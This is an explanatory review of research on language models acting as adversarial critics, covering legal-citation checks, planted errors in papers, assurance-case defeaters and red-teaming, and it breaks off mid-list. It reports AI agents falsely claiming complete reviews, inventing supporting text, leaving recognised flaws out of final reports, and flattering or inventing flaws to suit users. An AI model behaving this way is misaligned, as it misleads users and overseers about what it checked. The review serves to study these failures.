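# Are Language Models Effective Adversarial Critics of the Systems They Evaluate?

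## What is an adversarial critic, and how can its criticism be scored?

An adversarial critic is a person or model whose task is to find ways a system fails, not to judge it overall or improve it. The system may be a research paper, a program, a safety argument (a written case that some technology is safe enough to use) or another AI model. In recent years, researchers and companies have increasingly given this task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

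*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the main ideas of red teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religion. It dates the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team stood in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. Red teaming now means testing any system by trying, as an opponent would, to make it fail. In the definition that *STAR* (2024) adopts, a red teamer deliberately tries to produce unwanted behaviour that an ordinary user would encounter only by accident.

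In 2022, researchers used language models for both halves of this work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had one model write test questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries. Their measurements suggested that models do not state all the flaws they can recognise.

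Saunders and colleagues separated several tasks. One was to say whether a summary contained a flaw, which is close to grading. Another was to write a comment pointing out the flaw, which is criticism, and another was to correct the summary, which is help. A reviewer usually does some of each and also weighs strengths against weaknesses. A critic looks only for weaknesses and, unlike a grader, isn't limited to fixed headings. That limit can matter a lot. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model graded conversations with agents that carry out transactions. Of 30 confirmed patterns of behaviour, 15 fell in areas for which the grading scheme had no heading, so a grader could spot a failure there and be unable to record it.

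### Why a helpful model might be a poor critic

Helpfulness tuning is training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer the raters will prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the widely used version:

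P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the learned reward, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training pushes the language model towards answers with a high r, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The formula has no term for truth, so r will favour true answers if raters reliably prefer them, but it will also favour agreement if raters tend to reward that.

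Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues prove that light tuning increases it whenever, on prompts where the user is wrong, agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Tuning is probably not the only cause, though. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, before and after this kind of training. Every untuned model already leaned towards a claim in the prompt, and leaned further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger, so an untuned model would not be a neutral critic either. Post-training added a tendency to give way in conversation. When the user objected without offering a reason, the untuned models mostly kept a correct answer, while the released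 versions dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely. These were mostly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much carries over to a long critique.

A model rewarded for pleasing answers may produce criticism that looks thorough but misses what matters. Models seem to try to please more when no one can check the answer. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave undeserved praise in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and in 1.3% on economics questions with a known answer. Research papers and safety arguments presumably fall in between.

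Making a critic harsher does not cure sycophancy, because some users want harshness. Reporting a false flaw to such a user is also sycophancy, though a less familiar form. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument. It asserted a flaw in none of ten cases when it had no saved information about the user, but in all ten when a saved note recorded that the user had once asked for strict or blunt criticism. With the note, it called one step of the argument a straw man, though without the note it praised the same step for avoiding a false choice.

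Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the worry directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They hid defects in sets of files (software, project plans, mathematical proofs), asked agents built on twelve current models to review them, and compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those runs it explicitly claimed that its review was complete. Agents missed 58.2% of the hidden defects when they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file.

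Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%) than those that falsely claimed a complete one, so the false claim can hardly be causing the misses. But it leaves readers unaware that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest training as a possible explanation, since a report that admits gaps may be rated lower than one that claims to cover everything, but they did not test this.

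### Four steps from a flaw to a useful report

A useful critic has to notice a flaw, judge that it matters, report it, and show that it is real. A score that only records "missed" doesn't show which of these steps failed.

Whether a critic notices a defect depends first on what it reads. In the file reviews, agents reported a hidden defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Judging what they have read is a separate skill. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe two critiques of the same faulty program. One identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes two accurate quibbles. The second contains no mistakes but is probably less useful. The researchers therefore had people score separately whether a critique caught a known bug, whether it left out any clear and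 severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs.

A model can also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) describes a run in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a contract containing four planted contradictions. Their private notes recorded that the cap, the warranty and the ownership clauses all failed towards the same party, but the final report flagged none of the four contradictions. Fukui picked this run as an illustration, so it shows that such omissions can happen but is little evidence of how often they do.

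Showing that a flaw is real is easier in some fields than in others. Researchers can test an attack on a program by running it, but they have no such test for an objection to an argument, and a model's own verdict is an unreliable substitute. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model reviewed 112 diagrams of arguments that were correct according to human annotation. It objected to 11 of them, and it gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% of the 112 when researchers made the identical request three times.

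### Recall, precision and a worked example

Critics are scored mainly on recall and precision. Recall is the share of the known flaws that a critic finds. Precision is the share of its reports that describe real flaws, and the rest are false alarms.

Suppose a system has 20 known flaws, 14 obvious and 6 subtle. A critic files 30 reports, and 12 of them identify real flaws, each a different one. Eleven of those flaws are obvious and one is subtle.

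| | Flaws present | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Subtle | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Precision is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Someone checking the reports has to read an average of two and a half for each real flaw, which may be tolerable, but they have to read all 30 to get the one subtle flaw.

Most people would quote the 60% figure, but it depends heavily on the mix of obvious and subtle flaws. If the same critic reviewed a system with 18 obvious flaws and 2 subtle ones, and caught each kind at the same rate as before, its recall would rise to about 72%. With 6 obvious and 14 subtle flaws, it would fall to about 35%. Overall recall is therefore hard to compare between studies that use different mixes of flaws.

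The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from one success in six tries, which gives a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 64%. Running the critic again on the same flaws may not narrow it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model looked for planted flaws in programs that predict medical outcomes and found them in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each program always agreed, so the researchers treated the 72 runs as 24 independent tests and reported a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

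Recall and precision also trade off. A critic that lists more problems is more likely to find any given flaw but also more likely to include nonsense, as McAleese and colleagues found throughout their work on code. High recall therefore means little unless we also know how many problems the critic listed and how it performs on a system with no flaws.

Scoring criticism this way requires known flaws, which can be planted or natural. A planted flaw is an error the experimenter inserted on purpose, while a natural flaw arose without the experimenter's involvement and was confirmed later. McAleese and colleagues used both. The natural bugs were typical of what models get wrong, but people tended to find them easier to spot because a person had already caught every one. The planted bugs were harder to spot, more severe, and unlike the errors models make by themselves. Good recall on natural flaws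 may therefore overstate a critic's ability, and results on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

Incomplete answer keys also lower measured precision. A system with planted flaws usually has some natural ones, and if the experimenter counts only the planted ones, a critic that finds the others will be marked wrong. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, 218 of the reviewer's 261 raw objections concerned labels that the researchers had filled in mechanically, and most of these objections were correct. The researchers left them out of the count of errors, but a mechanical comparison with the answer key would have counted them all as false alarms.

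### What "subtle" means

The worked example took the line between obvious and subtle for granted. Studies draw it in different places, and often don't say where.

A flaw can be subtle because it is small, such as a changed sign in a formula or a one-word edit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the model missed only one planted flaw, the reversed effect that changed the predictions least. A flaw can also be subtle because spotting it takes special knowledge. Some of the programmers whom McAleese and colleagues paid to review code missed bugs because they did not know the software library.

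Other flaws take several steps to find. In Fukui's documents, each planted contradiction was between two distant sections, neither of which was wrong by itself. When one copy of the model read the whole document, nine of the ten models he tested found between 62% and 79% of the contradictions. When five copies each read a part, the same nine found between 0% and 26%. So how subtle a flaw is depends partly on how much of the system the critic can see.

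A flaw can also be an omission, such as a missing control group, which leaves no faulty sentence to point at. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), a model-based procedure caught 8 of 11 planted flaws, and the three it missed were all omissions. When the model could read the full test paper for each check, it caught all 11, which suggests that the misses came from how the procedure selected passages for it to read.

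A subtle flaw can also be defined circularly, as one that critics miss. McAleese and colleagues asked the people planting bugs to check that a model critic overlooked each one in at least one of three attempts. This produces hard tests, but it ties their difficulty to one critic at one date, and a newer model may catch the same bugs easily. A claim that models do or don't find subtle flaws is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of "subtle" the study used.

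### Attack surface and coverage

Recall measures how many of the flaws a critic finds, but people who use a critic may also want to know where it has looked. A system's attack surface is all the points and ways in which someone can make it fail. Coverage is the share of that surface, or of the flaws in it, that the critic has reached.

Whether an agent touched every file is a weak measure of how thoroughly it read them. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Of the runs that touched every file, and so had complete coverage by this measure, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

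An attacker can also have narrow coverage despite a high attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure sought. It can raise this rate by finding one weak spot and attacking it repeatedly. Feffer and colleagues describe human testers who, short of time, kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there, and they warn that areas that are harder to attack may go completely untested. Models also repeat attacks that work. One attacker model that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word.

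Stating coverage as a percentage requires first listing the whole surface. This is trivial for a set of files, but Feffer and colleagues consider it impossible for a general-purpose AI model. Any percentage for such a model therefore refers to a list that somebody chose, and flaws outside that list can at best be estimated statistically.

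## Do models find subtle flaws in papers and safety arguments, or only obvious ones?

Models find many subtle flaws in documents, but they miss far more subtle flaws than obvious ones. How many they miss depends on what makes the flaw subtle. Legal citations are the clearest example, because an experimenter can make an error progressively harder to spot without changing the task.

### Legal citations at three levels of difficulty

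Lawyers in the United States support legal claims by citing earlier cases, often down to the page. A citation to a real case can still be wrong if the page doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models notice such errors. Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs (the written arguments that lawyers file), treated them as correct, and altered them in three ways. An easy error replaces the cited case with one from an unrelated document. A medium error replaces it with another case cited a little earlier in the same opinion, so the subject matter is similar. A hard error keeps the case and changes only the page number.

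| Change to the citation | Recall, court opinions | Recall, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: unrelated case | 94.8–99.8% | 93.0–100% |
| Medium: case cited nearby | 73.6–93.0% | not tested |
| Hard: same case, wrong page | 36.5–60.6% | 51.5–82.7% |

The ranges cover fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All fourteen did better on briefs than on opinions at the hard level. Verma suggests this is because briefs make narrower claims, so a wrong page stands out more, but did not test this explanation.

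The prompt marked the citation to check and included the text of the cited page, and the model only had to answer yes or no and give its reasons. So when a model missed a flaw, it can't have been because it looked in the wrong place. A critic reading a whole brief would have to find the suspicious citation first, and would presumably do worse.

Some of the hard errors may not be errors, because another page of the same case can support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample, and their labels matched Verma's 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Bad labels could explain some of the misses on court opinions but probably not most, since even the best configuration missed 39%.

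That best configuration, GPT-4o, also flagged 34.9% of the correct citations in court opinions, so some of its recall comes from a general tendency to flag citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of the correct citations but caught just 36.5% of the hard errors. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning did better than either on balance. It caught 59.8% of the hard errors and flagged 13.1% of the correct citations.

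Verma then read hard errors that GPT-5 had accepted. In one, the opinion quotes a sentence about analysing statements in context but cites a page that describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something equivalent. GPT-5 invented a statement like this in about two-thirds of the misses. It seems to have recognised that the page came from the right dispute and treated that as support. Where the claim contained a direct quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the page in 92% of the misses, so a plain text search would have caught most of these.

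Verma also tried a prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. Recall on hard errors in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points. False alarms rose too, and Verma concludes that the models became more suspicious overall, not more selective. The results look a little better than that, because recall rose by more points than the false-alarm rate in 13 of the 14 configurations. For Claude Opus 4.6, recall rose by 15 points and the false-alarm rate by one. This suggests that at least some of the models were able to check a page properly but often failed to do so with the plain prompt.

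### One hundred planted errors in psychology papers

Most critics have to review a whole document without being told where to look. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, ten in each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, ranging from statistical mistakes to conclusions that generalise too far. Litvak then ran the papers through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

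The errors in the first set were so basic that the models caught them straight away, and Litvak had to replace them. It took several rounds to make errors that were hard enough, and he had to delete sentences as well as alter them. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the meta-analysis needed, and in another he removed the sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure.

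On the final set, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71 of 100, and Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. These numbers depend on when Litvak stopped making the errors harder, so 71% is not an estimate of the share GPT-5.5 would catch in a typical paper. On the discarded set, the figure would have been near 100%. The comparison between systems is more informative, though Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors.

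Combining the results of different systems helped a lot. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught nothing new, so the gain came from differences between systems rather than extra attempts. Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, but it caught more of the errors that the best single model missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

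Reviewers would have to read many comments to use this feedback. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard produced 3,641 in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because Litvak did not check whether comments that matched no planted error were correct, and the original papers had flaws of their own. Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments and Reviewer3 made 125, so the number of comments may explain part of the gap between their scores of 71 and 30. But GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments and caught five fewer errors than it did with high reasoning effort.

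The answer key is also somewhat rough. Litvak built the benchmark with Claude's help, had a model judge which comments matched which errors, and spot-checked the results instead of checking all 100 errors by hand. He thinks a few of them may be wrong but that the overall pattern would hold.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's disclosures about preregistration (filing a study's plan before running it) and its statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

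Whether that counts as a miss is debatable. Plenty of sound psychology papers presumably carry no such statement, and a critic that sees only the edited paper can't tell a deleted statement from one that was never written. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask anyway. That seems right here, since the question is easy to ask and the answer matters, but the argument would be less convincing if applied to every detail a paper might have included.

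### Why missing text is hard to notice

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler version of the problem in *AbsenceBench*. They gave a model a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked it to list the missing lines. A short computer program can do this perfectly. They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall and precision into one number and reaches 100% only if both are perfect.

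The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model did better than 40% on code. To check that the deletions were the problem, the researchers also inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset and asked three models to find them. In poems, all three scored about 99.5% at finding inserted lines, but only 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding deleted ones. Strangely, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing.

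Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model processes each word by weighing all the other words available to it and drawing on those that seem relevant. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves the model nothing to draw on. They therefore tried putting the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models improved by more.

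This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show the model where to look, which would help under almost any explanation of why the task is hard. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better at comparing two versions of a poem.

Litvak's omissions are harder to detect because the critic has no original to compare the paper with. Detecting one requires knowing what a complete paper would contain and recognizing that an item is missing. Giving the critic a specific item to look for may avoid this difficulty, as it seems to have done in the climate-policy audits once the model had access to the whole paper.

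### Small slips can be harder than bad experiments

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. One model rewrote passages to introduce an error, and a second model discarded changes that were only typos or weren't errors. A critic received credit only if it quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it. The study cites FLAWS, a 2025 benchmark, as a similar exercise on papers from the machine-learning conference ICML.

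The best result came from GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reviews a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. It caught 71.6% of the errors in the 24 papers that the researchers used for the more expensive models. Litvak notes that this is close to his own result, but the match is probably a coincidence, since both numbers depend on how hard the experimenters made the errors to find.

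The breakdown by kind of error is more interesting:

| Planted error | GPT-5.5 with one prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local slip in a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The bottom row covers errors such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript, which a reader can catch within a single equation. GPT-5.5 caught fewer than half of these, but it caught most of the other errors, which require understanding a paragraph or the whole paper. So models find more than just the obvious errors. They seem to do better with errors expressed in sentences than with errors expressed in symbols.

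The 47.3% is uncertain for two reasons. Nguyen and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which could matter a lot for checking algebra. They also examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid. The doubtful cases clustered in two kinds of error, one of which was changed numbers, so some of the apparent misses may be harmless edits.

OpenAIReview helped much more with errors in prose than with errors in formulas, presumably because a running summary of the paper doesn't help check a single line of algebra. Pooling six models in OpenAIReview raised recall to 83.3%, 11.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, pooling the general-purpose models gained 20 points. Both studies found that the errors different models catch overlap only partly, but how much additional models help depends on the test.

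Both studies also included Reviewer3, which did badly in each, with recall of 30% in Litvak's and 26.5% here. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it returns a short list of priorities rather than a full list. Its low recall may therefore reflect what its designers wanted it to report more than what it can detect.

Tests with planted errors leave out some of what human reviewers care about most. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI reviews of 70 real papers with the official human reviews. Humans wrote only 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. Researchers don't plant a lack of novelty, so none of these recall figures measure whether a model would spot it.

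The researchers also run OpenAIReview as a public website and examined 283 comments that users had voted down. A model sorted these comments and classified 43 as demands for detail that the reviewed paper could reasonably leave out. This suggests that a critic tuned to press harder on omissions, and so catch Litvak's last seven errors, would probably make more of these demands.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

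Planted flaws may be a poor guide to natural ones. Nguyen and colleagues worry that errors written and filtered by models could be skewed towards mistakes that models easily notice, which would inflate recall. Verma avoided this problem by swapping citations according to fixed rules, after pilot tests in which models asked to corrupt a passage often damaged unrelated text. But Verma doesn't claim that a wrong page number is typical of the mistakes in real filings.

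Litvak also notes that he spread his errors evenly over his categories, though nobody knows how common each category is in published work. If omissions are common, a critic that caught 71 of his errors could do much worse on real papers.

The best-known test on natural flaws suggests that models miss most of them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 flaws from 83 published papers in a dataset called SPOT. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every flaw, and each was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Most other models caught almost nothing.

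But SPOT contains a different mix of flaws. Of its 91 flaws, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, a kind that neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues planted. Within four attempts at each paper, o3 caught none of the image flaws but 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. The very low overall figure therefore reflects o3's trouble with images more than its ability to follow an argument.

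The precision figure may also be too low, since Son and colleagues counted every report outside their list of 91 errors as a false alarm. They defend this choice with case studies involving specialists, which suggested that the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list.

Extra attempts helped more here than in Litvak's test, where reruns added nothing. Across all of SPOT, o3 caught 18.4% of the flaws on one attempt and 37.8% within four, and models rarely found the same flaw again on a later run. One possible reason is that a model near the limit of its ability catches flaws partly by luck, whereas the newer models in Litvak's test consistently caught or consistently missed each error.

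A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the dense ones, caught 26 (89.7%).

Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside the 21.1% from 2025, but they acknowledge that their more lenient grader makes the numbers hard to compare. The older figure also covers every kind of flaw in SPOT, including those in images. A fairer comparison is with the 62.6% that o3 caught on equations and proofs, although o3 had four attempts. Models have probably improved, but by less than the difference between 21.1% and 55.2%.

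One of the flaws that only one of the two Google set-ups caught was a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis. Gemini accepted the claim in a single reading, while the tool produced a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. Gemini's mistake looks like the same failure as GPT-5's with the casino page, where the model accepted a statement that sounded right without checking it.

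Mathematics also allows a rough comparison of planted and natural flaws. With one prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 45.8% of the planted slips in formulas and numbers and 60.0% of the planted errors in reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with one prompt, caught 55.2% of the natural errors (16 of 29). This is a weak check, because the models and graders differ and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's result is roughly 38% to 72%. Still, it gives no sign that planted mathematical errors are much easier to catch than natural ones. There is no similar check for Litvak's psychology errors or Verma's page numbers.

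Using natural flaws also introduces biases. SPOT includes only errors that someone had already caught and the authors had then acknowledged, so it excludes any that everyone missed. A newer model may also have seen the retraction notices in its training data, and the last stage of Google's tool searches the web. Some of the tool's 26 catches might therefore rely partly on existing reports of the errors.

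Unpublished papers mostly avoid this second problem. Google offered the tool to authors who were about to submit to two computer science conferences. Of the 124 authors at STOC, a theory conference, who answered a survey, 11.6% said it had found a significant error in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 35.4% of 733 respondents said the same. Respondents may not be typical, and recall can't be calculated because the total number of errors in the papers is unknown. But these were natural flaws that the authors had missed in their own work, so some were presumably subtle.

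Nguyen and colleagues found weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They paired highly regarded machine-learning papers with poorly regarded ones, as measured by citations, awards and review scores. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made more comments on the poorly regarded paper 83% of the time, though nobody had asked it to judge quality. Its comments on real papers must therefore reflect something about the papers themselves, but this result doesn't show which comments are correct.

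### Safety arguments

Engineers often set out a safety argument as an assurance case, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims and those rest on evidence. A defeater is a reason a claim may not hold. If the claim is that a drone has enough charge to finish its mission, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about a notation for writing assurance cases, and its answers averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5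 (incorrect). It knew the notation well, but the questions didn't test whether it could find weaknesses in a real assurance case, which the researchers left to later work.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. The researchers showed the model one claim at a time and asked for every defeater (a reason the claim might not hold) it could find. Of 123 defeaters written by people, the model fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

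GPT-3.5 is much weaker than the models in the studies of papers, but its task was easier, which makes the result less impressive. The human defeaters were doubts worth considering, and most of them didn't point to an actual mistake in the argument. There was also no limit on how many GPT-3.5 could offer, and anyone who lists enough things that might go wrong with a drone battery will match most of another person's list. Gohar and colleagues also saw redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as doubts about the budget, but didn't measure how common they were.

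GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider was that the system would not shut down the beam unless it detected the loss of a particular 10 MHz signal. An analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this question. As with Litvak's omissions, no sentence in the text was wrong, and the critic had to question something that nobody had written down. For the drone, however, GPT-3.5 suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked, including interference from attacking birds, which does happen.

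In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026, first published at a 2025 conference), Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner trained simple classifiers to predict human ratings of a model's defeaters. GPT-4 had written the 172 defeaters, about the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control, for an earlier study. Two people had rated how well each one stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

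Their most useful finding is that the two reviewers agreed little. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Gohar and Lutz's reviewers reached 0.81, but they only had to decide whether a model's defeater matched one on a list. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.84 overall, but the featured version scored only 0.43 to 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time. If two reviewers can't agree on which objections are good, a classifier that imitates them can't show which ones are.

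Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon (2025), who argues that people have come to use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions, which are different from flaws in logic. Bird attacks and faulty battery monitors are hazards. A model that lists hazards well may be useful to a safety engineer and still fail to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Testing this would require planting errors in the reasoning of an assurance case, as Litvak did with psychology papers, and running current models on it, which none of these three studies did.

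## When a model passes a flaw, did it fail to see it or fail to press it?

A model that passes a flaw may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and not objected. A model that didn't notice needs more knowledge or ability, while one that noticed may only need a different question or a clearer place to object. Two experiments from October 2026 come closer to separating these cases than the tests on whole papers did. Both suggest that recent models let through many flaws they can recognise, though some models, especially weaker ones, also fail to notice flaws.

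### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a real experiment and a slightly damaged copy of it. They started from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. A model rewrote experiments from these papers as proposals, typically about 1,050 words long, and then planted one flaw in a copy of each. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text. The most common flaw changes a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody can tell which caused the result. Other flaws give one method more tuning than its rival, or let information from the test data leak into the method.

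This produced 1,858 pairs. The researchers showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if the model chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first design would score zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and did about as well on the rest. As with Litvak's psychology errors, these scores depend on how hard the researchers made the test, because they removed pairs that a panel of models found easy.

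Many of the errors depended on which design the model read first. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 43% of pairs right in both orders, 871 pairs (47%) right in only one, and about a tenth wrong in both. Its accuracy over single readings was about 66%, because each pair it got right in only one order counts as half. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the sound one.

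A split result could just mean that the model favours whichever design comes first. To check, the researchers gave another model a description of each planted flaw and had it read the reasoning behind the correct choice. In 801 of Opus 4.6's 871 split results, that reasoning identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a problem. So for about 43% of all the pairs, Opus 4.6 could find and explain the flaw, yet it chose the flawed design when the same two texts appeared in the other order. Across 19 models, the share of split results with such reasoning was 85.5%. Two other models rechecked a sample of these judgements and mostly agreed with them.

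This is good evidence that the models could see the flaw. It doesn't show whether they saw it when they chose wrongly, because the check covered only the correct choices. Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning for the wrong choices and found that the models often named the relevant problem and then dismissed it.

Models sometimes dismissed a flaw for surprising reasons. In one case, the model identified that captions leaked some of the answers but chose the flawed design because it disclosed the leak, while the original didn't specify its procedure. In another, the model counted agreement with common practice in the flawed design's favour. Models also treated added detail as a sign of rigour and repeated the flawed proposal's justification as evidence. One model called the exclusion of certain failures from a win rate "a red flag" when the two designs appeared in one order, but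 praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed.

If this carries over to real papers, an author could weaken a model's criticism just by admitting a problem or describing it in detail. That would be bad, because disclosing that test answers leaked doesn't make an experiment more informative.

### Judging one design at a time

Showing a model two nearly identical texts together makes the task easier, because the difference between them points to the passage that matters. A critic normally has only one version. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had models score each proposal separately, three times, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

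Opus 5 again did best, with 68.8%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had on single readings of the paired designs. Writing a scoring guide for each item did not close the gap. Models also tended to succeed on different pairs in the two formats, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26. This makes it hard to divide the flaws into ones a model can see and ones it can't, because whether it catches a flaw depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

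Some of the apparent failures probably aren't failures. The researchers had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs. Each reviewer chose a design without knowing which one contained the planted flaw, then read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and important. After adjusting for the larger share of hard cases in this sample, the researchers estimated that 86% of the benchmark's pairs were valid (95% interval, 81% to 91%). Among reviewed pairs that three of the strongest models all got wrong, only 66% were valid. In most rejected cases, reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse.

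The reviewers also had trouble with the task. They preferred the flawed design in 73 of the 210 pairs, and in 46 of those cases they agreed that the flaw was real after reading about it. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human performance, partly because they had selected hard pairs. But it suggests that people, too, can let a flaw pass until someone points it out.

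### Telling the model that a flaw exists

If a model sees a flaw but gives it too little weight, it should do better when told that a flaw is there. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 hard pairs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the ordinary prompt with four variants:

- The prompt says that one design contains a deliberate flaw and asks which one.
- The prompt also names the category of flaw, such as data leakage.
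- The prompt doesn't mention a planted flaw but supplies critiques of both designs, sorted by severity.
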